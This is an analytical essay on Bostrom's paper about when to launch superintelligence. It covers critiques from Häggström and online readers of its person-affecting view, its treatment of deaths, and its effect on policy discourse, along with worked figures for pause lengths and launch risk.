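Consent is especially important here because people's interests conflict. Bostrom explains that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch, and many of them have less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. Advocates of patience should take this seriously, since it is easier to recommend a twenty-year delay if you expect to be alive at the end of it. But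 unlike surgery, which endangers only the patient, a launch timed to suit an 80-year-old would also endanger her ten-year-old grandson.

How much old people would gain depends on how much they would value extra centuries of life. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's life. This view would favour the young and justify much longer delays. He answers that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people past 70 still value their lives, but it is little evidence of how they would value living for centuries.

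The model also ignores how deaths are distributed. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. One critic pointed out that his formula would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years per person, compared with 40 without the launch. Most people would find such a launch monstrous. But if nobody knew in advance who would survive, each person would have the same chance of survival as in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction. Anyone who would accept that risk of extinction but not the certain deaths has to explain why the certain deaths are worse.

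### What people care about besides their own years

Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences Bostrom's model assumes. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. He expects most people to think the question is crazy rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and someone with a terminal illness might answer differently. But he is right that Bostrom derives people's interests from a formula instead of asking them what they want.

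Readers raised a similar objection when Bostrom posted the paper online. They pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss love for children, which is a reason to wait, and that people also love their parents, which is a reason to hurry. He argues in the paper that the two reasons might roughly cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but as Häggström notes, the argument leaves out people's concern for future generations.

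Some online critics were harsher about the person-affecting view itself. One compared it to asking what a man should do if he wanted to stay alive and didn't care how many others he killed. Bostrom answered that it is not the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated morality, or be represented by some of the delegates in a moral parliament, and that philosophers often have to study such parts separately. He had studied the impersonal view on its own in earlier papers such as *Astronomical Waste*, and he thought it was even further from how governments make decisions. His critic replied that governments do plan for future people, for example when they store nuclear waste. Bostrom pointed out that they spend far more on the present population.

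Bostrom's defence justifies writing the paper, and he is probably right about what governments spend. But a government can care much less about future people than about its own citizens and still care whether humanity goes extinct, and even modest concern for the future changes the results a great deal. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the basic example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's equations then allow a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

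Readers also objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine, or in freezing the dead to revive them later, would justify a longer wait. But he thought medical progress had been slow, and that few people would choose to be frozen. His paper includes a scenario in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause in this scenario would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3 for people who discount the future at 3%, and 14.9 years for those who discount it at 1.5%. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though the decision about how long to wait depends on it.

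### From a model to a slogan

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the online note, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström regards the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom respond to charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies.

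But Bostrom's wording makes it easy to use the paper as a guide to policy, as Häggström fears. The slogan about harbours is advice, even though he introduces it as only a possible practical upshot. He also sounds more confident in the PDF, where "it becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, than in the online version, where this only "becomes plausible".

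Some readers treated the paper as a recommendation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a headline in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*, 2026) that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", though he added underneath that a pause might make sense at the very end. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced Bostrom's abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance.

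That November, wolajacy (2026) argued against any pause in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, writing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", a line very close to Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. wolajacy also wrote that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become permanent, but he thinks a brief one would do the most good once AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely.
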